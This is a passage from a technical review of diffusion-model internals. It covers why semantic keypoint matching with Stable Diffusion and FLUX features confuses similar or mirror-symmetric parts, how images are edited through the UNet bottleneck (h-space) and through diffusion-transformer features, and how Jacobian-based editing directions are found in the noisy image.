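*RelGeo* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens when the first choice is wrong. For each query point, the researchers computed the cosine similarity at every location in the second photograph and kept the five highest separate peaks. First-choice accuracy is the share of queries whose highest peak is within the PCK tolerance of the correct point. Top-five coverage is the share with at least one of the five peaks within that tolerance, which is the highest accuracy that reordering the peaks could achieve.

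The tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DIFT and FLUX with DiTF, which corrects for massive activations. Across five benchmark settings, when the first choice was wrong, the top five included a valid match 41% to 69% of the time. Chance would explain only a small part of this. The tolerance circle, within which a match counts as correct, covers about 3% of a square box around the object, so five random points in the box would include a hit about 15% of the time.

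On SOCO's object test, every query falls into one of three groups:

| Outcome, % of queries | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 48.89 | 56.58 |
| First choice wrong, valid match in top five | 24.02 | 26.87 |
| No valid match in top five | 27.09 | 16.55 |

Top-five coverage, the sum of the first two rows, rises from 72.91% with Stable Diffusion to 83.45% with FLUX. First-choice accuracy rises less, from 48.89% to 56.58%. FLUX therefore finds valid candidates more often, but there are also more cases where it picks an invalid candidate first despite having a valid one in its top five.

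Some of these errors don't involve confused parts. The peaks can be very close together on the feature grid, so a valid candidate may be right next to a first choice that just missed the tolerance. Other errors involve unrelated parts. In one example, a point on a face matched a location beside a hand.

Dai and colleagues therefore also measured part identity more directly. They took queries for which the second photograph had at least two annotated points of the same concept, and checked how often the correct point had a higher similarity than all the others. Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded 63.17% of the time and FLUX only 59.66%. (The test in *SOCO* selects and averages queries differently, so its 76.8% is not comparable.)

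FLUX can be worse at this ranking and still have the higher first-choice accuracy, because searching the whole photograph also requires rejecting the background and every unrelated part. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because FLUX's features were averaged over eight draws of noise and Stable Diffusion's used one. Extra draws helped DIFT on SPair-71k, so this difference probably does not explain FLUX's lower ranking accuracy.

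Similar parts seem to interfere with matching. When the second photograph had more than one annotated point of the concept, the share of queries in which a valid candidate was passed over rose from 18.24% to 26.33% for Stable Diffusion and from 19.29% to 31.01% for FLUX. However, the two groups of queries involve different photographs, so differences in pose or scale may contribute.

### What improves the choice

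RelGeo tries to correct the choice by adding information about the particular pair of photographs. Some of this information comes from the diffusion model's attention layers. RelGeo compares the queries from each photograph with the keys from the other and favours associations that are strong in both directions. The rest comes from RoMa, a separate network trained to match different views of the same scene. RelGeo converts both kinds of information into extra entries in the feature vectors, then matches by cosine similarity as before.

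On SOCO's object test, the full method raised Stable Diffusion's score from 48.89 to 58.02 and FLUX's from 56.58 to 64.52. With only the diffusion model's attention information, the scores were 51.07 and 58.89. This information also barely helped the models identify parts, as accuracy in ranking points of the same concept stayed at about 63.1% for Stable Diffusion and rose from 59.66% to 61.44% for FLUX.

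RoMa alone scored 62.58 on the object test, more than RelGeo with Stable Diffusion and only two points less than RelGeo with FLUX. So although RelGeo shows that it is possible to choose better among the candidates, most of its improvement comes from outside the diffusion model.

A check that needs fewer resources is to match each candidate back to the first photograph and see whether it returns to the starting point. *Déjà Vu* (2026) re-ranks candidates this way and gained 7.2 points on televisions, 6.3 on potted plants and 4.9 on chairs, whose repeated edges, leaves and legs are in distinguishable places. Mirror-symmetric parts are harder because if a left ear is about equally similar to both ears in the other photograph, both candidates lead back to roughly the same place, and the check cannot separate them.

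### When position points to the wrong part

A matcher can sometimes choose the correct side without representing left and right. If two cats face the camera, their left ears are on the same side of the picture, so it can match them by position alone. Wang designed a test to expose this shortcut.

The test uses pairs of left and right keypoints that are well separated in the target photograph. The position cue is the half of the object's bounding box, left or right, that a point lies in. In an agreement case, the correct target point is on the same side of its box as the query point, and its counterpart is on the other side. In a conflict case, the two target points' sides are reversed. Wang compared the two conditions within the same target photographs and pairs of parts, so that the difference between them would not come from some photographs being easier than others.

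The main frozen models in this study were DINOv2 and DINOv3, not diffusion models. Wang ran each model on a photograph and its mirror image, then took half the difference between the two feature vectors for the same point to isolate the component that changes under reflection. Using this component, DINOv2 chose correctly on 70.7% of all eligible queries. In the matched comparison, its accuracy was 86.7% when position agreed with the correct side and 19.6% when it conflicted. Guessing would give 50%, so DINOv2 systematically chose the wrong side in the conflict cases.

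The only diffusion-based system in the study was GeoAware-SC, which combines Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DINOv2 and is trained with keypoint supervision. With its full features, it was correct 90.6% of the time overall and 81.6% under conflict. Because of the keypoint training and the DINOv2 features, this result is weak evidence about unrefined diffusion features, which Wang did not test. Stable Diffusion's good score at choosing between wheels on SOCO could therefore still depend partly on position.

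Wang also found that features that are better at telling two marked points apart are not necessarily much better at finding one of them in a photograph. In GeoAware-SC, the reflection-sensitive component was slightly better than the full features at choosing between the two points. But using it to help select candidates across 88,328 queries corrected 330 matches and introduced 315 new errors.

### Is the information missing or unused?

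These failures may occur because the features don't encode which part is which, or because they do but cosine similarity fails to use that information. In the second case, what two paws' vectors have in common could outweigh a small component that distinguishes left from right, as with FLUX's massive activations.

Experiments with learned read-outs support the second reading. *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Semantic Left-Right Understanding of In-the-Wild Images* (Wang, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) trains a small network to label each pixel of an object as left or right, using frozen features from Stable Diffusion and DINOv3. The network learns without side labels, from 3D models and photographs along with their mirror images, which swap left and right. On SPair-71k keypoints it was correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a cosine comparison of the same features with stored templates.

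That comparison exaggerates the failure of cosine similarity, because the template method first had to divide the keypoints into two clusters without labels, and the clusters did not necessarily match left and right. Its accuracy was about 96% in two categories and below 58% in the other sixteen, as would happen if the clustering usually failed. On rendered 3D models, where the templates had correct side labels, cosine matching reached 80.4% and the trained network 87.4%. This test was easier for cosine matching because the templates came from the same 3D model as the test image.

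These experiments also used DINO features, but Choi's sequence model used only FLUX features. It scored 80.5 on SPair-71k after training on keypoint labels. About 60% of the keypoints are ambiguous, so even if all its errors were on those, the model matched roughly two-thirds of them correctly. Diffusion features alone can therefore support much better matching of ambiguous keypoints than DIFT's score of 42.5 on them suggests. Some of the improvement may still come from learning where the annotated parts usually appear, and Choi notes that the features of left and right eyes or ears still follow similar paths across noise levels.

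When Dünkel and colleagues trained a linear layer on 100 image pairs, Stable Diffusion's score on the object test rose from 49.0 to 54.4, while DINOv3's rose from 55.5 to 69.2. They also changed the image size, so the layer may not account for the whole difference. Even so, Stable Diffusion's small gain suggests that reweighting its features is not enough to stop it from confusing left with right or one repeated part with another.

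The evidence suggests that diffusion features contain orientation and some part identity, but in a form that makes it hard to find the correct paw by comparing single vectors. The training objective may be one reason. To remove noise from a paw, the denoiser needs to predict its shape, direction and surroundings. A near left paw on a cat facing one way looks much like a near right paw on a cat facing the other way, so representing them differently may barely improve the prediction.

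The difference between left and right matters more when a prompt specifies a side. Zhang and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 struggles to draw a cat raising its left front paw or a car with its right front door open. They show only a few sample images, and the problem may come from how the text encoder represents "left" and "right" rather than from the UNet.

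## Editing images through the UNet's bottleneck

The part-matching studies only read a UNet's activations. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited the activations at the bottleneck to see how the image would change. They used diffusion models trained without text on one kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches, and left the weights unchanged. By adding a vector to the bottleneck activations during generation, they could make a photographed face smile, look younger or have curly hair.

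A GAN (generative adversarial network), an older kind of image generator, generates a picture in one pass from a single vector. Moving that vector in a fixed direction often changes one attribute, such as age. Researchers wanted a similar way to edit images with diffusion models. The obvious equivalent of the vector is the starting noise, but earlier attempts to edit it had produced distorted pictures or the wrong change.

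### Why a change to the predicted noise nearly cancels

Another option is to alter the denoiser's output at every step. The difficulty is that one DDIM step uses this output twice:

x_s = sqrt(alpha_s) P + D

P is the predicted clean image, which the sampler gets by subtracting the predicted noise, eps. D = sqrt(1 - alpha_s) eps is the noise that it puts back, which Kwon and colleagues call the direction pointing to x_t. If a researcher adds a shift, delta, to eps, the sampler subtracts more noise in P and puts more back in D. The two effects have opposite signs:

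change in x_s = ( sqrt(1 - alpha_s) - sqrt(alpha_s) sqrt(1 - alpha_t) / sqrt(alpha_t) ) delta

If the predicted noise shifts by 0.1 in a small step from alpha_t = 0.25 to alpha_s = 0.2525, the first part of the step changes by -0.0870 and the second by +0.0865. These changes nearly cancel, leaving about -0.0006. Kwon and colleagues prove that the remainder is negligible when the steps are small. When they added random noise to both parts throughout generation, the picture looked almost identical to the original.

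Their solution, the asymmetric reverse process or Asyrp, changes only the first part:

x_s = sqrt(alpha_s) P(shifted) + D(original)

In the example, the full -0.0870 now remains, about 150 times as much as before. But the UNet must run twice at each step, because the sampler needs both a shifted and an unshifted prediction.

The proof shows less than it may seem to. Rearranging the ordinary DDIM step gives

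x_s = sqrt(alpha_s / alpha_t) x_t + c eps

where c is the same small coefficient that multiplies delta. Everything the network contributes to a step passes through this coefficient, and the contributions still add up to a picture over hundreds of steps. A shift that points the same way at every step can add up too. Longer steps also weaken the cancellation: going from alpha_t = 0.25 to alpha_s = 0.30 in one step leaves 12% of the change in the first part.

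Later experiments support this. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues applied their bottleneck edits to both parts of the step. After they adjusted the size of the shift, the results looked very similar to those with Asyrp. The asymmetry therefore amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for it to work.

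### Finding a direction for "smiling"

Asyrp needs a shift to apply, and Kwon and colleagues obtained it from CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and texts in a common space. For a smile, they compared the texts "face" and "smiling face". They then trained a small network of two layers, which receives the bottleneck activations and the noise level and returns a shift for them. Its training loss has two terms:

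loss = a (1 - cos(change in picture, change in text)) + b |P(shifted) - P(original)|

The first term uses CLIP to compare the change in the picture with the change in the text, and is small when the picture changes in the same way as the text. The second term penalises changes to the rest of the picture. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three consumer GPUs.

To edit a photograph, the researchers first recover its starting noise by DDIM inversion. To add a smile, they apply the shift from noise level 1,000 down to 513, because the large features of a picture form early in sampling. The sampler then runs normally until level 167, after which it adds a little fresh noise at each step to improve fine detail. Larger changes need a longer editing interval, which ends at level 446 for the style of a Pixar film and at 321 for that of a Frida Kahlo self-portrait.

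They also trained the small network on other layers of the UNet. Shifts in the six layers nearest the input hardly changed the picture. Shifts just before and after the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune, and shifts in later layers caused severe artefacts. This supports editing at the bottleneck, though the comparison uses only sample pictures and one way of finding shifts.

Eighty participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. They preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary facial expressions, 76.8% for churches, and 63.1% for changes outside the training data, such as turning a person into a Neanderthal. These figures measure how good the edits look, not whether the bottleneck has a regular structure.

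### Are the directions shared, linear and stable?

Kwon and colleagues tested the structure in several ways, mostly by inspecting pictures. They optimised a shift in the bottleneck to add a smile to one photograph, then applied it to others. The other faces smiled too, whereas a shift to the predicted noise, optimised the same way, distorted them. Replacing each image's own shift with the average shift from 20 images made almost no difference.

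Multiplying the shift by different amounts tested whether its effect was linear. The smile grew or shrank gradually, and a negative multiple removed it, although training had used only positive ones. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced a face that was both.

To test whether the shifts were stable across noise levels, Kwon and colleagues averaged them over the whole editing interval and applied this one vector at every step. The results were again similar, with occasional small differences in details such as hair. The distance between each step's own shift and the average grew as generation went on, and they suspect that the consistency weakens towards the end.

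A last test used random shifts of the same length as the shift that adds a smile. At the bottleneck, these changed the picture slightly but kept it realistic, and even shifts three times as long gave realistic variations. Haas and colleagues also tried random directions, but found that pictures deteriorated quickly at larger scales.

The transfer between photographs and the negative multiples are the best evidence that the directions are concepts the model already had, because nothing in the training required either result. Finding a shift that works is weaker evidence. The bottleneck in the face models holds 32,768 numbers, and an optimiser guided by CLIP may be able to find a combination that produces a smile even if no activation normally has anything to do with smiling. Asyrp could also produce Pixar characters with a model trained only on photographs of faces, which makes it harder to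 argue that the model already had a concept for every direction.

### Directions found without CLIP

Haas and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for directions in the activations themselves. They used three methods, mainly on a UNet from Google trained on photographs of celebrities.

The first method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck activations at every step, and computed the components separately for each step. An editing direction consists of the same-numbered component from every step, such as the second. Several of the leading components changed the pose, gender or age of the face, and one changed the smile. Random directions of the same length changed the face very little.

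These components capture what varies across many faces, so they tend to miss local changes such as a closing eye. The second method starts from a single picture and asks which small shifts of the bottleneck activations h_t would change the prediction most. The answer lies in a Jacobian,

J_t = d eps / d h_t

whose leading right singular vectors are the directions sought. They also change the predicted clean image most, because at a fixed x_t that image depends on h_t only through eps. The matrix is too large to compute in full, so the researchers found the leading vectors by repeated multiplication. They obtained directions that open the mouth, close the eyes or raise the eyebrows, and a mask can restrict the search to one region of the picture. Although each direction came from one face, it had a similar effect on others.

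This Jacobian is taken with respect to the bottleneck features, whereas the denoiser Jacobian is taken with respect to the noisy image. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) connected the two spaces by using the UNet's features to choose directions in the noisy image.

Both methods leave it to a person to look at the edits and name them, which *SCALEX* (2025) criticises as an obstacle to large-scale analysis. The same is true of the method in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which learns directions by training two networks. One applies numbered shifts to the bottleneck, and the other compares the pictures before and after to guess which shift was applied and how large it was. This training rewards shifts that are easy to tell apart, even if the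 resulting pictures are meaningless. On handwritten digits, the first network turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern for a given shift. The directions became interpretable only after the researchers added a third network that penalised unrealistic pictures.

### Adding a smile by subtraction

The third method of Haas and colleagues uses labelled examples. They had a classifier score generated faces for an attribute, took the highest and lowest scorers, and averaged the differences between their bottleneck activations:

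v = average of (h with the attribute - h without it)

edited h = h + gamma v

Suppose three of the 32,768 numbers at one step are (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for a smiling face and (1.0, 0.5, 3.0) for an unsmiling one, so the difference is (1.0, 0, -2.0). A new face has (0.4, 1.2, 2.0). Adding the difference multiplied by gamma = 1/5, the strength Haas and colleagues used in their demonstration, gives (0.6, 1.2, 1.6). The sampler makes the same kind of addition to all the numbers at every step, which makes the new face smile.

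The difference between a smiling person and an unsmiling one also includes everything else that distinguishes them, such as age and pose. Averaging over many pairs removes most of this. In the bottleneck, a handful of examples gave a stable smile direction, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200 for a similar result. Because the model and the arithmetic were the same in both cases, the comparison shows that smiling has a much simpler form in the bottleneck than in the noise.

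Averaging can't remove attributes that regularly occur together. If people with glasses in the training photographs are often older men, the glasses direction will also make a face older and more masculine. Haas and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from one direction its projection onto the others:

new v_1 = v_1 - (v_1 · v_2 / ||v_2||^2) v_2

They edited 100 random faces at a time and used CLIP to score the effect on five attributes. The glasses direction gave these results:

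| Change in CLIP score | Original direction | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Before the correction, the glasses direction affected age and gender about twice as much as glasses. Only two of the five directions had their largest effect on the intended attribute, compared with all five afterwards. But the corrected glasses direction affected hats almost as much as glasses, even though the correction was meant to prevent this. Directions can be at right angles in the bottleneck and still have overlapping effects on the picture, because the decoder that turns the bottleneck's activations into the picture is not linear.

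### What the bottleneck leaves out

Haas and colleagues also swapped the complete bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every step, while each image kept its own starting noise and sampling noise. High-level features such as gender switched between the images, but the backgrounds stayed with their original images. The bottleneck therefore strongly influences who appears in an image but doesn't determine the whole image.

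The rest can reach the result through the skip connections or through the noisy image itself, since at each step the sampler carries x_t forward and adds only a small correction from the network. An edit at the bottleneck does not affect the skip connections in the step where it is made. But it changes the next noisy image, which the encoder takes as input, so in later steps the skip connections also carry some of the edit.

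The decoder has learned to combine bottleneck and skip activations from the same noisy image, and an edit can disrupt this combination. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) encountered this problem in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* when they combined the bottleneck features of two pictures to put the content of one into the other. According to the summary of that work in *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the length of the bottleneck vector correlates with the size of the skip features, and breaking this relation causes visible artefacts.

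Simple addition usually changes the length:

||h + v||^2 = ||h||^2 + 2 h · v + ||v||^2

If v is at right angles to h and three-quarters as long, h + v is 25% longer than h. Sun and colleagues therefore rotate h towards a new direction and keep its length fixed. They report more faithful and more selective edits than the methods they compared. Small additions change the length very little, so the objection is consistent with the linearity that Kwon and colleagues saw, but it gives a reason to expect trouble with strong edits.

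*GeoNaviDiff* also takes its attributes from a GAN. The GAN reconstructs a photograph and makes an edited version, and a network learns to predict the corresponding rotation in the diffusion model's bottleneck. Sun and colleagues chose this design because they think the bottleneck contains rich semantic information but no ready-made set of separate controls, which is a more modest view than the title of the 2022 paper suggests.

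### Sparse channels in a model of many things

Faces are a favourable case because every picture contains the same parts in roughly the same places. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) studied a UNet trained without labels or captions on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs of animals, objects and scenes. The network is small, has no attention layers and works on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its middle block, the equivalent of the bottleneck, has 512 channels, each a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs.

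The researchers averaged each channel over all positions and over several draws of noise, which reduces a picture to 512 numbers that cannot be negative. To see how many of the d channels were active, they computed the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of a_i)^2 / (d × sum of a_i^2)

If 128 of the 512 averages are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio rose within the encoder blocks and fell within the middle and decoder blocks. At the output of the middle block it was about 0.2 to 0.3, equivalent to roughly 100 to 150 active channels per picture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues infer that the network starts to remove noise in the middle block by suppressing channels that mostly contain noise.

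Some channels were active for most photographs, while others responded to very few, such as those showing dog faces, a bird on a branch or a regular lattice. The pattern of active channels varied less with the noise level in the middle block than elsewhere. More noise mainly lengthened the vector without changing its direction, though activity collapsed when there was almost no noise. This agrees with the stability that Kwon and colleagues measured for their editing shifts in a different network.

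To learn what the 512 numbers specify, the researchers generated new pictures that had to share them. Starting from noise, they alternated between adjusting the noisy image until its 512 numbers matched those of a target photograph and letting the denoiser remove some noise. The resulting pictures resembled the target in overall layout and in kinds of detail, but the small details were in different places. Averaging over positions should have discarded the layout too. It probably survived because the network pads the edges of its grids with zeros, so its deeper channels respond differently near a border. Because the procedure changes the noisy image and not the channels, it shows what the numbers constrain but does not directly test what each channel does.

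Kadkhodaie and colleagues then grouped the photographs by these numbers with a standard clustering algorithm. Some groups matched a type of object, but many did not. One contained various round things, another contained athletes and dogs on grass, and dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed. The clusters were better separated than ImageNet's own classes, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the algorithm looks for compact groups and the people who labelled ImageNet did not. In a better test, the algorithm started from the centres of the labelled classes and still moved the photographs into groups of similar-looking scenes.

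Kwon and colleagues had encountered the same problem in a brief experiment with an ImageNet model. They wanted to turn oranges into other objects, but pictures of a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange produced different bottleneck activations, so they had to collect similar pictures before they could learn a direction.

Sparse channels may explain why. Most faces probably activate many of the same channels, so one shift can work for all of them. Photographs of different subjects activate different channels, so a shift that works for one subject may involve channels that another never activates. No one has tested this explanation by directly comparing a face model with an ImageNet model.

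### From faces to text-to-image models

Haas and colleagues found that even for churches and bedrooms, directions were less interpretable than for faces, whether they came from principal components or Jacobians. Finding directions from labelled examples might work better, since the attribute doesn't have to be a main source of variation, but the published tests of that method used faces.

In the celebrity face model, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers and the bottleneck has a sixth as many, so the network compresses the picture. Stable Diffusion's bottleneck is larger than its latent. Its cross-attention also brings the prompt into layers on both sides of the bottleneck, which gives information about the picture's content another way to bypass it. Kwon and colleagues did not test Stable Diffusion and warned that its bottleneck might have a different meaning.

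There is some evidence that the approach carries over to text-conditioned latent diffusion models. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applies Asyrp to one of these models to imitate painters. This imitation is a new use for the bottleneck, since Kwon and colleagues had found that Asyrp rarely changed a picture's overall style. The bottleneck activations of works by different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. But the clusters show only that the activations differ between artists, not that editing them changes the style. Other layers might distinguish the artists just as well, since their works differ in colour and texture. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 tests of transfer, linearity and stability on a broad range of prompts.

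*Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) tries to produce one typical picture of a concept such as "dog" by adjusting several starting noises until their paths through generation converge. It cannot simply average internal activations, because no decoder turns an average into a picture and the semantic space changes from one noise level to the next. This change in the space is a reason for caution about stability, but it is compatible with the earlier finding, because the activations can move a good deal during generation while the difference between smiling and not smiling stays about the same.

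Text-to-image models also allow edits through the prompt. *ELROND* (2026) finds directions in the vector for a word and adds them before the denoiser runs. This works in SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with a UNet, and in the transformer Flux Schnell. Such edits are practical but reveal less about the denoiser. *SCALEX* makes this objection to prompt editing in general, arguing that the directions mainly reflect what the text encoder has learned about language.

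### Is there a counterpart in diffusion transformers?

A standard diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, but the activations of all its patches after any block contain everything the later blocks receive about the noisy image. These activations therefore describe the image more completely than a UNet's bottleneck does, but less compactly.

In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) looked for editable features in PixArt, a text-to-image transformer with 28 blocks. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each block. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Here, about 5% of the features were active at once. Because activations change with the noise level, each autoencoder also receives the timestep t and uses it to rescale its input. To find the features for a concept, they averaged the activations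 from 1,000 images that showed it. Some features responded to objects, some to parts such as an eagle's beak, and others to shadows or to whether something was near or far.

Huang and colleagues edited pictures by changing these features at the second-to-last block and converting the result back into ordinary activations. In their examples, this removed the Rococo style from a building, turned a building to face another way, and made a person older. The effect grew with the number of patches they changed. They also describe a consistent direction between a feature and its edited version at each noise level, which resembles the shifts in h-space. They do not report tests that would establish a close similarity, such as learning a direction on one picture and applying it to unrelated ones.

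They based their choice of block on a test of image quality. They replaced a block's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the effect on FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). PixArt scored 7.30 without replacement.

| Block replaced | FID |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10.49 |
| 10 | 8.92 |
| 27 | 7.64 |
| 28 | 7.34 |

The results don't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the later blocks contain richer semantics. A reconstruction error at block 4 passes through 24 further blocks and can grow in each, while an error at block 28, the last block, passes through no others. Late replacement would therefore do less damage even if the early blocks had all the meaning. The last block also has a better FID than the second-to-last, which the paper calls the most effective location, and images from the two match their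 prompts almost equally well.

In the paper's main numerical test of editing, the method reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 17.8% to 0.64%, but the baseline was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a UNet. The evidence that edits work on transformers is mostly sample pictures, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has trouble with complex edits.

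## Finding editing directions in the noisy image itself

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck to edit, but every denoiser turns a noisy image into a predicted clean image. Researchers can therefore look for editing directions in the noisy image. They want a faint pattern that makes the finished face smile or gives it longer hair when added at a single noise level. Most patterns have no such effect, because the denoiser removes them along with the noise. Researchers can use the denoiser's Jacobian to calculate which patterns survive.

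### What the denoiser Jacobian measures

If we add a small change v to the noisy image x_t, the predicted clean image changes by approximately J_t v, where

J_t = d(predicted x_0) / d x_t

The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the rate at which element i of the predicted clean image changes with element j of the noisy image. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum:

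J_t = sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

Each right singular vector v_i is a pattern to add to the noisy image, and the left singular vector u_i is the pattern that appears in the predicted clean image as a result. The singular value sigma_i is the factor by which the denoiser amplifies or shrinks the pattern. All these vectors have length 1. The v_i are at right angles to one another, as are the u_i, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest.

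Suppose a picture has only two pixels and a denoiser replaces both with their average. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 brightens both predicted pixels by 0.1, so sigma_1 is 1. Brightening one pixel by 0.1 and darkening the other by 0.1 leaves their average unchanged, so sigma_2 is 0.

For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the Jacobian has almost 39 billion entries. Researchers avoid computing them all by using the power method. They start with a random pattern v, compute J_t v, multiply the result by the transpose of J_t, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. Each round amplifies the strongest direction more than the others, until the pattern points almost entirely along it. Running several patterns at once, while keeping them at right angles to each other, gives the few strongest directions.

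### Directions that move the bottleneck

Park and colleagues used a different Jacobian in 2023. Kwon and colleagues had already found roughly linear editing directions in the bottleneck, so Park's group looked for the changes to the noisy image that move the bottleneck activations h_t the most. The matrix they needed was

K_t = d h_t / d x_t

They measured the length of a change v by its effect on the bottleneck:

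||v||_pb^2 = ||K_t v||^2 = v^T K_t^T K_t v

This is a pullback metric, which measures lengths in one space using distances in another. Here, the length of a change to the noisy image is how far it moves the bottleneck activations, so two changes can be equally long even if they look very different in pixels. Among all changes of ordinary length 1, the first right singular vector of K_t has the greatest pullback length.

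To edit a photograph, the researchers invert it with DDIM, denoise it to the chosen noise level and compute the leading directions there. Finding 50 takes three to four minutes on a consumer GPU, and finding three takes about ten seconds. They could then add v to the noisy image directly, but they got cleaner pictures with

new x_t = x_t + gamma (eps_theta(x_t + v, t) - eps_theta(x_t, t))

which adds the change that v causes in the predicted noise. They do not know why this works better. The sampler then finishes the picture without further interference.

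A control experiment supports the method. Random directions badly distorted the pictures, but when the researchers first projected a random direction onto the space spanned by the leading singular vectors, the picture stayed clean and changed in a recognisable way, such as in pose. The evidence consists of sample pictures, but they come from both a face model and Stable Diffusion.

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt also affects K_t. The researchers computed directions with the prompt "Lion" and then generated the picture without any prompt. All the leading directions made the animal more like a lion. A word can therefore change which patterns in the noisy image the network is sensitive to, even if it isn't used in the rest of the generation.

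Some directions changed more than one attribute. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, probably because few women in the training photographs have beards. In Stable Diffusion, some edits changed the picture abruptly instead of gradually, and directions computed at pure noise often had drastic, unexpected effects.

### Coarse and shared at high noise, fine and local later

The directions depend on the noise level. In models trained on one kind of image, directions computed at pure noise changed large features such as age or species. At a noise level of 0.6, they changed details such as facial expression or the colour of a nose. The patterns also became finer as the noise fell.

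*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, measured how evenly the singular values were spread. At pure noise a few directions dominated, while at lower noise the values were more equal. The researchers based the number of directions they kept on this spread, keeping about 25 at pure noise and about 100 at the lowest noise level they used.

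To test whether different pictures share directions, Park and colleagues took the leading bottleneck directions of each of 15 images and measured the angles between the spaces those directions span. The spaces were most alike at pure noise and grew less alike as the noise fell, so transferring an edit from one picture to another worked well at pure noise but poorly at 0.6. In this method, the directions that work on many pictures are coarse, and fine control needs directions computed for the individual picture.

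How much the directions change between noise levels also depends on the training data. They changed little in a model trained on celebrity faces but a lot in one trained on ImageNet. This fits the previous section's finding that bottleneck directions are less regular in models trained on varied scenes.

The researchers also computed directions in Stable Diffusion with 50 different captions. Captions with similar meanings gave similar directions, especially at high noise. Below a noise level of about 0.7, the directions for different captions became more alike, which suggests that the prompt has less influence on the network's sensitivity once the picture has taken shape.

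### Objections to the pullback metric

Measuring distance at the bottleneck ignores everything the skip connections carry past it. In *Be Tangential to Manifold*, Saito and Matsubara (2025) make this objection to all methods that treat an intermediate layer as a complete description of the image. A direction could change the bottleneck activations a lot and barely change the image, or the reverse.

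Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, criticise a different pullback metric, which measures distance in the finished picture. A sampler that adds no noise pairs each starting noise with exactly one picture, so any path between two pictures has a matching path between their starting noises, and the metric gives both paths the same length. The shortest path between two pictures, in pixel values, is a straight line. For two pictures of faces, the midpoint of that line is their average, with both faces showing through, so the metric doesn't account for what real faces look like.

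The proof requires a one-to-one map, but the map to the bottleneck isn't one-to-one. In the celebrity face model, the bottleneck is much smaller than the picture, so many noisy images must have the same bottleneck activations. A straight line in the bottleneck would also be less of a problem than one in pixels, since bottleneck edits along straight lines often give realistic faces. The proof is also about long paths between pictures, while Park's edits use only the directions around one noisy image.

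As an alternative, Karczewski and colleagues measure the distance between two noisy images by how much the probabilities of the clean images each could have come from differ. At pure noise, these probabilities are the same for every noisy image, so all distances would be zero. To avoid this, the researchers treat the noise level as an extra coordinate. The shortest path between two photographs then adds enough noise to erase what is specific to the first and removes noise to arrive at the second. On 200 pairs of ImageNet photographs, the length of this path had a correlation of 53% with SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity. Its correlation with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, was about -7%, so the distance does not track perceived difference.

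Saito and Matsubara base their metric on the score, which is the predicted noise divided by -sqrt(1 - alpha_t). It points towards more probable noisy images. Under their metric, a change to the noisy image is short if it hardly alters the score. The Jacobian of the score, S_t, is closely related to the denoiser Jacobian:

J_t = (I + (1 - alpha_t) S_t) / sqrt(alpha_t)

The denoiser keeps a pattern v in full, scaled by 1 / sqrt(alpha_t), if v does not affect the score, meaning S_t v is zero. It removes v if S_t v equals -v / (1 - alpha_t), because J_t v is then zero. A short path under this metric therefore follows changes that the denoiser keeps as part of the picture.

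They tested this by hiding the middle frame of three consecutive video frames and reconstructing it from the outer two at noise level 0.6. On natural scenes, the mean squared error was 0.0088, compared with 0.0121 for linear mixing of the two noisy frames. GeodesicDiffusion, a 2025 method whose paths favour the most probable noisy images, had an error of 0.0133 and tended to smooth away fine texture. These experiments moved between two given images, and neither paper shows that its metric finds better directions for changing one attribute of a single image.

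### How few directions, and how linear?

In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Chen and colleagues use the denoiser Jacobian J_t itself instead of the bottleneck. Skip connections are then no longer a problem, because the derivative covers every route through the network.

They first measured how many directions the denoiser responds to. An exact count would be useless, since a trained network rarely has a singular value of exactly zero. A common solution is to count the values above a cutoff. Chen's group instead defined the numerical rank as the smallest r for which

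(sigma_1^2 + ... + sigma_r^2) / (sum of all sigma_i^2) > 0.99^2

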